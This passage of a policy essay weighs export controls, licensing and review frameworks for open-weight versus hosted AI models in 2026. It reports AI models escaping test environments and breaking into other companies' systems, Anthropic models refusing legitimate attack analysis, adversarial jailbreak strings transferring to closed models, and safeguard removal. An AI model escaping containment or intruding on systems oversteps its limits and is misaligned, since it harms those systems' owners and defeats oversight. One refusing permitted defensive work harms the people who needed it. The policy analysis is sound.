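Commerce withdrew the Anthropic directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In 18 days, the government had caused two models to go offline worldwide, readmitted selected users to one of them, and then lifted the restriction altogether. A licensing authority can act on early and uncertain evidence when access is hosted because it can reverse the restriction later. It is unclear whether the shutdown made anyone safer, since nobody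 knows what attacks the models would have helped with in those weeks, and people who used them for defense lost access too.

The shutdown also gave customers a reason to prefer models that no government can switch off. The day after the letter, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business, in any country, could run the model on its own hardware. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this release, and two that soon followed in Brazil and Japan, as responses to American policy. The letter may well have shaped the advertising, but Z.ai could hardly have trained a model overnight. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that rise must have had other causes, since the directive came so late in the period. Their underlying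 worry is still reasonable for any licensing scheme. If a regulator can suddenly cut off hosted models but leaves downloadable ones alone, some customers will move to the models it controls least.

### Whether sending a prompt is an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS enforces, require licenses for sending certain goods, software and technology out of the country. They also cover some transfers within it. If a company in California shows a controlled design to a foreign engineer, the law can treat this as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. Commerce invoked both the export and deemed-export rules against Anthropic, even though a person who uses a hosted model never receives the model.

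The fullest analysis, Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, finds the government's position weak. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Someone using Fable sends a prompt over the internet and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code. When BIS revised its rules in 2016, it explained that merely potential access to a technology is not a release, and that even a brief look at an item is not necessarily one. Direct access to the weights would probably count as a release.

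In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of cloud software by people abroad is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still has them on its website. The Remote Access Security Act, now before Congress, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now.

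Commerce would probably point in reply to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, as the Stanford researchers did with LLaMA. Anthropic itself has often warned that foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, have extracted abilities from its models this way. The government could argue that if answers can transfer a model's abilities abroad, access to the answers amounts to a release of the model.

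Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled person can, with slow and difficult work, recover something like the source from the object code. The regulations nevertheless exclude object code from the definition of a deemed export. If object code doesn't count as a controlled release just because someone could laboriously extract the source from it, a model's answers shouldn't count as one just because someone could use them for distillation.

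The comparison is helpful, but it applies only to foreigners inside the United States, because the exclusion concerns deemed exports. A more practical objection is that distillation takes many queries, but the letter required a license even for a foreign user who sent only one. A rule aimed at distillation would limit how many queries each customer can send, or require the host to look for suspicious patterns. The distillation argument is also stronger for open weights, since anyone who has downloaded a model can generate as many answers as they like with no host watching.

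Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer from a model might itself be controlled technology if it contains information necessary to develop an item that the export rules already cover. Under this theory, nobody would need to show that the model had been released, because the user receives the answer. But Commerce imposed the requirement on the two models by name and did not identify any controlled items that their answers would help to develop.

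Both legal grounds that Commerce cited have weaknesses. One was a provision on military-intelligence users in particular countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for using such a provision to require a license for every foreign person. The other was a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It is broader, but doesn't settle whether giving someone access to a model is an export. The January 2025 diffusion rule would have been a clearer legal basis, at least for controlling the weights, but BIS had abandoned it.

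On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued in federal court in Washington to have the directive set aside. It argued that Commerce had exceeded the authority Congress gave it, and that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has protected from some trade restrictions. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later, so a court may never rule on these arguments. Under current law, the argument against the government looks stronger. A legislature that wants to license hosted access would do better to write that into law than to leave officials to stretch the meaning of "export".

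### Why published weights fall outside the export rules

The same regulations exclude published technology and software under 15 C.F.R. 734.7. Material generally counts as published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on, for example through posting on an open website. A developer that puts a model's weights online for anyone to download and share fits this description well. After such a release, BIS could not have sent a hypothetical American counterpart of Z.ai a letter like the one Anthropic received, or at least not on the same legal basis.

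The exception makes sense for published research. Forbidding a company to send a foreign customer something the customer can download anyway achieves little, and Harvard Law Review adds that the exception reflects the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. For model weights, though, it has the same odd effect as the exception in the diffusion rule: developers who can still withdraw access face the license requirement, while those who publish their weights escape it.

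According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might have been able to use the exception too, because so many people had access to its software. This seems doubtful, because people can use a hosted model without obtaining a copy of it. But if letting a customer use Fable releases the model, as the government's theory holds, then Anthropic had released it to everyone who signed up, which makes the argument harder to dismiss. Commerce could answer that those customers were not free to pass the model on. The argument fails for Mythos in any case, because only approved organizations could use it.

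The rule on publication predates modern AI models and depends only on whether information is already public, so its treatment of open weights does not mean that export lawyers have judged them to be safe.

### A review framework for closed models only

The administration completed the framework for the voluntary reviews by its August 1 deadline and presented it to companies at the White House on August 4. It did not publish the framework, so public knowledge of it comes from people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define the last two conditions. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that it applies only to American models with state-of-the-art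 abilities in cybersecurity and hacking, most likely those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese open-weight models are also exempt, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Chinese news site 观察者网 in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026).

The exemption spares developers a 30-day review, during which a company would have to limit its own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. Although the program is voluntary, industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later. OpenAI delayed its newest models while the administration finished the framework.

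One possible justification is that open models are less capable. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, observed that open models did not yet match the best American ones. But a capability threshold would exclude weaker models without mentioning openness. An explicit exemption makes a difference only when an open-weight model is capable enough to meet that threshold, which is when a review before release would be most useful. Another possible justification is that Chinese developers probably wouldn't hand their models to the American government, but that doesn't explain why American developers of open models are exempt.

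The exemption fit the administration's wider policy. The White House adviser David Sacks had publicly championed open-weight models. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office hosted the August meeting, said at a conference that the government intended to support American open-source AI. He also argued that any regulatory regime would be out of date within 48 hours of completing its process.

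Companies had lobbied for this as well. On July 24, the chipmaker Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies and organizations published a letter urging policymakers not to restrict or ban open-weight AI prematurely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories, according to Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent the following week, and Nvidia staff took part in the August 4 meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

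Nvidia develops open-weight models itself, but its larger interest is in selling chips. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that the company gains from every additional model that creates demand for its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter* (2026) points out that businesses running open models on their own machines, unlike the largest cloud companies, have no chips of their own design to use instead of Nvidia's. Anthropic, the main opponent, also had a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government review of open and closed models alike. The sequence of meetings shows that supporters of open weights had access to the decision-makers, but not that their lobbying changed the result, because the administration already favored open models.

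The exemption may not be permanent. Officials told industry representatives at the August 4 meeting that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The framework reportedly states that nothing in it restricts open models "once they've been released", which would leave room for a review before release. By early December, the administration had not announced any such change.

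Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials made the exemption after comparing the risks of open and closed release or simply chose not to burden a part of the industry they wanted to encourage. The framework is therefore weak evidence that openness should count in a model's favor. In September, more than 25 groups from the left and right sent the White House a letter asking it to publish the framework. Two days after news of the letter, the text was still not public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview.

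There are good reasons to review closed models. In July, two of OpenAI's most advanced models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and 13. This happened during OpenAI's own tests, so a rule that applied only when a company published weights would not have covered it.

### The September accord

On September 29, Trump signed an AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). At the event, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

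The commitments had no dates until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The commitments remain voluntary. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

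The January standards are internal to the companies, unlike a federal standard that a model must meet before release. Their stated purpose is to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to the Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. None of the reported commitments depends on whether a company publishes its weights. Meta and Nvidia have released open-weight models, so their controls may well cover such models during development, but not the copies other people run after release. Neither company has to show its auditor or the government that a model is safe to publish.

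## The case that open release raises the risk

People who think open release raises the risk would reverse the American approach of 2026 and apply the strictest rules to models whose weights a developer plans to publish. Most of them accept that open models have done more good than harm so far. But they compare hosting a model with publishing its weights, and conclude that the same model can be safe enough to host but too dangerous to publish.

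### The argument

Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI and 21 co-authors made the fullest early version of the case in 2023, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Combined with the work of Anderljung and colleagues from the same year, it runs as follows:

1. Publishing weights admits everyone at once. In the words of Anderljung and colleagues, "all internet users could copy and use them", if they have the computing power.
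2. The developer can no longer watch for misuse, ban accounts or repair every copy.
3. The developer cannot reverse the decision. As Seger and colleagues put it, "there is no 'undo' function".
4. Users can remove the model's safeguards, or train it to be more dangerous than it was before.
5. For some capabilities, attackers gain more from this freedom than defenders do.
6. The same capability is therefore more dangerous in a published model than in a hosted one.
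7. A regulator that tolerates the same amount of harm from both should set a lower capability threshold for published models, and refuse publication above it.

Suppose a host's filters and account bans stop nine in ten attempts at misuse, while nothing stops people who have the weights. With equal numbers of attempts, publishing the model would lead to ten times as much harm as hosting it. A regulator that applied the same limit on expected harm to both would then have to prohibit publication at a lower level of capability than hosting. These figures are invented, but they show why the argument supports a stricter threshold for open models rather than a ban on all of them.

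Seger and colleagues estimated that Meta's largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million to train, but that anyone could rent the hardware to run it for about $4 an hour. An attacker might need only a few answers from the model, for example to find one critical flaw in the software that controls a power grid.

Removing safeguards can also be easy. Users could switch off the safety filter in an early version of Stable Diffusion by deleting a single line of code. Safeguards trained into the weights take more work to remove, but *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open models without them. Published weights can also help people attack closed models. Researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests, and found that the strings also worked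 on GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

Whether attackers gain more than defenders is harder to settle. Publishing ordinary software usually favors defenders, because attackers would find many of the flaws anyway and automatic updates spread the repairs. Seger and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, expect AI models to be different. Developers often cannot trace a model's flaw to its source, and their fixes tend to be partial. Many safety updates also remove abilities, which gives users who want them a reason to keep the old version. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and expect the balance to vary from model to model. Biology is probably their best example. Amodei argues in a July 2026 statement from Anthropic that a capable model might let someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defenses would take years to put in place.

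### Proposals to refuse or delay release

Seger and colleagues expected that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", and that better defenses might later make them safe to release. They did not claim that any model of 2023 was too dangerous. They listed licensing as one way to enforce decisions about release, alongside liability and fines. Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, went further that year. In remarks that Anderljung and colleagues quote, he called for a licensing regime under which the government could rule that models above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

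By 2025, some writers were applying nonproliferation, the effort to stop nuclear and other weapons from spreading, to the most dangerous models. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it "irresponsible" to publish the weights of a model that can create weapons of mass destruction. Its example is a model with an expert's knowledge of viruses, which could let people without that expertise engineer a biological weapon. The paper acknowledges that open weights have clear benefits, including for safety research, but recommends that independent experts evaluate any model suspected of such abilities before release. *Beyond the Binary* proposes tiers of release, in which developers would withhold a model until they could publish it safely, even if that meant never publishing it.

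Other researchers want an enforced gap between closed and open releases. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), an essay that opposes the idea, calls it "precautionary friction". Anderljung and colleagues compare withholding weights to computer security, where people who discover a flaw often keep it secret until the company releases a fix. Defenders could similarly use a hosted model to find and fix weaknesses before everyone gets the weights. Thinking Machines Lab, led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed such a staged path. According to SmarterX, it starts with a monitored API and widens access only when the evidence supports it.

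### What a license would demand

A licensing authority that accepted the argument would test what an attacker could make from the weights. Its evaluators would remove the safeguards, fine-tune the model on dangerous material such as virology papers, and connect it to useful tools. Seger and colleagues consider it crucial that outside testers can fine-tune a model before its developer publishes it.

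OpenAI ran a test of this kind on its own open-weight model, gpt-oss, in 2025. It delayed the release for more safety work, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks, and concluded that the model was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. On a test of practical knowledge and troubleshooting in biology, the larger version scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI measured its model against a shifting baseline, under its own rules and without outside oversight. The objection has merit, because a series of models could each pass as only slightly more dangerous than the last while the total danger grew a great deal.

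Even a thorough test establishes only a minimum for what a model can do. Anderljung and colleagues list ways users have improved models after release, such as asking them to reason step by step or giving them a search engine. An authority that licenses publication would need to leave a margin for such improvements.

If the model proved dangerous without safeguards, the developer would have to show that its safeguards survive tampering. The developer could also try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. After users disabled Stable Diffusion's filter, for example, Stability AI removed inappropriate content from the training data of later versions.

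A developer that could do neither would get permission to host the model, and could apply again later to publish it. Hosting would provide evidence for that later decision. If the host had to keep adding safeguards to stop abuse, Seger and colleagues would take that as a solid sign that publication would lead to misuse. They also note that developers who wait may lose customers to competitors who don't, which is a good reason to make any delay compulsory for the whole industry.

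### Would the same logic ban any general tool?

Much of the argument applies to any useful tool. A company that sells laptops cannot watch what its customers do with them, and some customers are criminals. AI Frontiers accepts restrictions on technology that is designed for unlawful use or has no other plausible use. It considers limits on general-purpose technology disproportionate when the evidence of serious risk is weak.

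This objection would succeed against a rule that refused every open model. But a model can be more dangerous to publish than to host without being too dangerous to publish. A translation model, for example, is harder to control once its weights are public, but regulators don't need to prevent its release. Refusal makes sense only for a model that could contribute to very severe harm. Even then, the developer could host the model, so people would keep most of its uses. They would lose the ability to run and alter it themselves, and AI Frontiers warns that they would come to depend on a few large companies.

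AI Frontiers is more persuasive when it asks for evidence. It wants regulators to restrict open models only if they pose an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. But strong evidence of harm may arrive only after release, as the NTIA conceded in 2024. A licensing authority could reasonably require good evidence of a model's capabilities, which tests can provide before release, without waiting for someone to do harm. AI Frontiers would accept compulsory outside evaluation before release if that proved necessary.

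### What OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for

According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied for developer licenses and for export controls on the most advanced models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023, and several OpenAI employees helped write the paper by Anderljung and colleagues. But the two companies' main policy documents from 2026 contain different proposals, and none of those discussed here includes a lower capability threshold for open weights.

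OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) calls for a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models. The full proposal, as quoted by longform.social, would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release. CAISI could recommend safety measures but not "approve or block deployments", so the evaluation would not be a license. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the plan for giving much more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the tests and thresholds it relies on. In September, Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, repeated the call for mandatory rules based on capability in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), adding that such rules should not become "open-weights policy by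 another name". He did not ask for export controls.

Anthropic's proposal is closer to licensing. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced models to airplanes and wants the government to have the power to block or reverse a dangerous release. Anthropic's summary of the accompanying proposal, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, limits the rules to models trained with more than 10^25 operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. The rules cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and the automation of AI research.

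A power to block is weaker than a license if the developer may go ahead until the government acts. The difference matters most for published weights, because an order that comes a week after publication is almost useless.

In its July statement, Anthropic rejects a blanket ban on open weights but asks the government for export controls to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and for action against large-scale distillation. Both measures would make it harder for Chinese companies to train strong models, including open ones, but neither would require a license to publish weights.

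Critics suspect the companies of trying to hold back their competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. It also reports Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture", in which rules presented as safety measures could protect the largest companies. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (2026) reports Amodei's reply in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones. The revenue and spending limits in Anthropic's proposal support his claim, but they fit poorly with the safety argument, because the size of the company publishing the weights doesn't change how dangerous they are.

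Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the companies' positions either. Google and OpenAI signed the July letter supporting open weights soon after it was published. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) notes that this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model all three depend on. Many of the argument's other supporters work at universities and nonprofits that have no model to sell. Seger and colleagues themselves warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage. That is a good reason not to let developers set the thresholds or choose their own evaluators, but it has no bearing on whether someone can strip a model's safeguards.

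### The facts on which the case rests

The argument is only as strong as several factual claims, and the answers may differ between biology and hacking, or change as the technology does:

- People who have the weights can remove the safeguards at low cost. If safeguards lasted, a published model would keep some of its protection.
- Hosts stop a large share of misuse. If attackers easily get past their filters and account checks, publication adds less risk.
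- The model gives attackers something that they cannot already get from earlier open models or other sources.
- Attackers benefit more than defenders from having the weights.
- A regulator can enforce a refusal, and the refusal slows down attackers.

Delaying open release may not give defenders enough time to prepare. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) observes that a state agency or an organized criminal group may be able to steal the weights, distill the hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders with little money often have none of these options, so withholding a model could delay a small hospital's security staff more than a hostile government. Giving defenders early access helps only if they put protections in place before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need nine months and a comparable foreign model appears after six, their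 protections will be three months late, even if the regulator delays publication for a year.

The paper still finds that withholding a model's weights can be the better choice, because it may delay some of the harm. Withholding is likely to work best against groups that can afford to run a large model but cannot steal or copy one. Tse and colleagues worry about well-resourced actors, but the richest of these could probably get around a refusal to release the weights.

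## The case that open release lowers the risk or adds little to it

Opponents of special rules for open weights tend to make three claims together, though each has different consequences for a license and someone could accept any one while rejecting the other two. The first is that most released models add little to what people can already do, which would make openness a poor reason to require a license. The second is that openness reduces risk, because more people can examine models and use them for defense, and because no single company or government controls them. The third is that a license requiring monitoring or recall bans open release in practice, however neutral its wording.

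### Most releases add little

Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wrote the AI Frontiers essay opposing keeping open models behind closed ones. He saw little evidence in August 2025 that open models had materially increased catastrophic risk. He thought the best models at the time gave attackers only "negligible advantages" and that other defenses still worked. Banks can block suspicious payments, security companies can fix software flaws, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons.

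Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to biology in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Information about biological weapons was online before chatbots existed, and restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment hinders an attacker whether or not AI helped with the planning.

*Model Panic*, a mid-2026 commentary from the think tank R Street Institute, adds an example from computer security. In April, Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos model to a small group of organizations because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Within weeks, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results on the same software by running several older open-weight models in parallel. R Street concludes that restricting access to Mythos did not keep others from getting the same ability. The comparison probably overstates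 the older models' ability, since the firms already knew that this software contained flaws worth finding.

All this is a good argument against requiring a license for every open model. It is weaker for the few models a licensing regime would target, because the first downloadable model with a dangerous ability adds more risk than the typical release does. Brooks's judgment that the advantages were negligible also predates Mythos. A regulator persuaded by this claim would require licenses based on capability, and could still consider openness when setting their conditions.

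### Scrutiny, defense and the concentration of power

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of July 24, argues more broadly that openness may be among the most important paths to safety. Its signatories concede that a developer loses control of published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. But they point out that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows. They add that if only a few companies can build the best models, only those companies' researchers get the deep access that safety research needs.

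Openness does not guarantee variety, though. Brooks counts more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's open Qwen family. A flaw in the original could survive in many of them, and no host could fix them all.

The letter also compares open weights to open-source software, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang did when he shared it on X, according to Lichtenberg (2026). The comparison holds in part. Outsiders can test an open model and look inside it as it runs, but nobody can read billions of weights the way a programmer reads source code to find a faulty line.

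*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices, while a free model running locally could check them for phishing and other attacks. Closed models can also refuse legitimate work. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in by OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models refused much of the analysis because their safeguards treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face turned to a version of Z.ai's open GLM-5.2, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026). Giving vetted defenders hosted access to a model with lighter safeguards might have solved the same problem.

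Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, but worries that a few private companies are coming to decide who can work with the best models and what research they may do. He cites an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen a model's answers to users who appeared to be training a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. Brooks calls the likely result "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies would depend on tools that they rent from a handful of companies and cannot inspect or change.

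Governments can also abuse the power to cut off access to a model. R Street describes the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's models in June as proof that Washington had found a "kill switch". Openly released weights can't be recalled, which makes a dangerous release hard to correct but also protects users from a company or government that would cut them off without good reason.

Publishing weights spreads only some of this power, because people who download a model can use and adapt it but still lack the money and chips to train its successor. Konwinski puts the cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and rejects "openness at all costs". He wants a well-funded research commons, in which universities and others would share enough computing power to work at the frontier. Brooks concedes that perhaps only companies with other profitable businesses can afford to give such models away,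 and that they may stop. Open release therefore depends on the goodwill of the kind of company whose power it is supposed to limit.

The 2024 Senate framework proposed that a licensing authority consider only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. An authority with that mandate could not consider the concentration of power unless legislators added it to the law.

### Licenses that only a host could satisfy

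Slater (2026) observes in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that safety proposals often assume one company develops a model, controls its distribution and governs what happens afterward. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026 shows the problem with this assumption. It would require covered developers to be able to shut down their models and to keep technical control over deployed ones, according to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*. Lieu's office lists suspending operations and ordering a complete shutdown among the powers the bill would create.

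Even if the House bill never mentioned weights, it would keep covered developers from publishing them unless the duty applied only to copies the developer controls, as in the amended SB 1047.

Some people on the other side acknowledge this effect. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that a few safety advocates have proposed policies incompatible with open weights and regard the loss of open weights as collateral damage. He thinks advocates should admit this openly. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accuses Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. Anthropic replied to the industry letter that it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (quoted in Willison (2026), *Open letters about AI development*).

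Brooks warns that many laws and bills create a "regulatory cliff" near the frontier by exempting models that took little money or computation to train. In the EU, for example, a developer whose open model crosses the 10^25 threshold loses its exemption and takes on duties that are harder to meet without hosting the model. He also says that courts and agencies disagree about what counts as reasonable care, and that existing guidance comes mainly from the practices of closed developers. A cautious company might keep its open models just below the threshold and close everything above it. Open models would then stay behind the frontier even though no regulator had decided that they should.

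How much a developer's burden increases at a regulatory threshold depends on the duties that apply above it. The increase is relatively small under California's SB 53, because open and closed developers owe the same reports. Regulators can avoid many accidental bans by specifying the result they want and letting each developer show how it will achieve it. The EU's code of practice, for example, specifies an acceptable level of risk as the result.

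The amount of computation used to train a model is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A threshold based on computation could therefore restrict a harmless open model and miss a more dangerous one.

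Even a better-drafted rule, one about results, would forbid publishing a model if tests show that it could help kill thousands of people once someone removes its safeguards.

### Regulating uses instead of models

Many supporters of open models would regulate what people do with AI and let developers publish weights without permission. A hospital would follow medical rules whether it used an open model or a closed one, and a fraudster would face fraud charges either way. AI Central's *Free to Build* describes President Trump's June order and the draft Great American AI Act as reflecting the same principle. For three years, the draft Act would bar states from regulating how developers build models but let them regulate deployment. It fits the principle only in part, since it also places binding duties on the largest developers.

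Stout proposes a variant, which he sums up as policing the API. The API provider can see new accounts, payments and patterns of queries, so it can often stop abuse more cheaply than anyone else. His main example is distillation. Anthropic reported that three Chinese laboratories had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Stout argues that restricting open models in response would protect companies from the consequences of their own weak security. He is persuasive about distillation, but no API provider can monitor an open model running on a private computer.

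Ball and Ramakrishnan find two larger problems with regulating uses. First, the rules can reach far more people than rules for developers would. A Texas bill, HB 1709, would have required impact assessments for AI that influenced decisions about jobs, loans and other services. An employer might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the post. Second, rules about use come too late for dangers that arise in training, such as a model learning to deceive people, which a customer can hardly be expected to notice.

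They would regulate large AI companies instead, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. This rule would cover a large developer whether or not it published its weights, but would miss a smaller one that released a dangerous model.

Rules about use are weak protection against catastrophic misuse on their own, because a terrorist will ignore them and punishment comes after the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore put more weight on resilience, meaning society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

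### Who would profit

The industry letter had more than 270 signatories by August 3, most of them companies. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips. CoreWeave and Together AI rent out computing power for running models. Meta and Mistral publish models of their own, and companies such as Uber and DoorDash would gain from cheaper AI. Some nonprofits also signed, including EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation. Three days after the letter appeared, Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, which asks regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", Axios reported.

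The letter also defends distillation as a normal technique, which surprised Willison. Developers of open models benefit from being free to train on the output of their competitors' closed models.

Several individual advocates have ties to the industry as well. Brooks led public policy for Stability AI before writing his essay, which AI Frontiers also lists as *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* (2025). Konwinski co-founded Databricks, a signatory. Kapoor is a fellow at Mozilla, another signatory, although he and Narayanan argue mainly from the history of earlier technologies. These ties don't refute anyone's argument, but a long list of signatories is better evidence of who would benefit from open models than of how safe the models are.

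### When open models approach the frontier

A weak open model adds little danger, but it also does little for defenders and offers little competition to the largest companies. As open models improve, both the benefits and the risks grow, and it becomes harder to argue that openness greatly helps defenders but barely helps attackers. Strong open models already exist. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Stout reports that even skeptics rated it about level with the best public models from early that year. Alexander writes that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

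Kapoor and Narayanan argued in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that restrictions can delay the spread of dangerous abilities by only a few months, because rivals catch up quickly. They would use those months to prepare hospitals, schools and power grids for attacks, pay people to report software flaws, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Governments would need to license releases, restrict open weights and limit even API access to capable models to hold those abilities back for longer. Kapoor and Narayanan expect such controls to keep expanding as the technology improves.

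Supporters can also cite *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which argues that attackers often find substitutes for a withheld model when poorer defenders cannot. Releasing the model could then help a small hospital a lot while adding little to what a criminal group can already do. The argument is stronger for hacking, where defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws, than for biology.

A delay of a few months may still be useful. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. Their argument is therefore compatible with briefly delaying publication of the first model with a new dangerous ability. In their 2025 essay, they also accept that open releases could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course.

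Alexander would wait for a different reason. He doubts that open weights are sustainable in the long run, but he expects small attacks to come before large ones and prompt governments to react. He admits that bioterrorism is rare enough, and AI progress fast enough, that a small attack might not come first. Even if one did, a ban could stop only later releases.

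## The case for one review of all models, with conditions graded by access

Some writers accept that publishing weights can make a dangerous model more dangerous, but don't want regulators to treat every open model as suspect. They want every sufficiently capable model evaluated before release, and several would use the results to decide how widely the developer may share the model. They disagree about whether openness should change the test, and about what should happen to a model that fails.

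### Proposals for a common review

MacCarthy (2026), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that developers should have to reduce risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish a model's weights. MacCarthy's example is Meta's Muse Spark. During a security test, the closed version 1.1 got onto the internet because a testing company had misconfigured the test, and it altered another company's internal systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of a newer version, 1.2. A program that exempts downloadable models, as the White House's reportedly does, could review version 1.1 and skip version 1.2.

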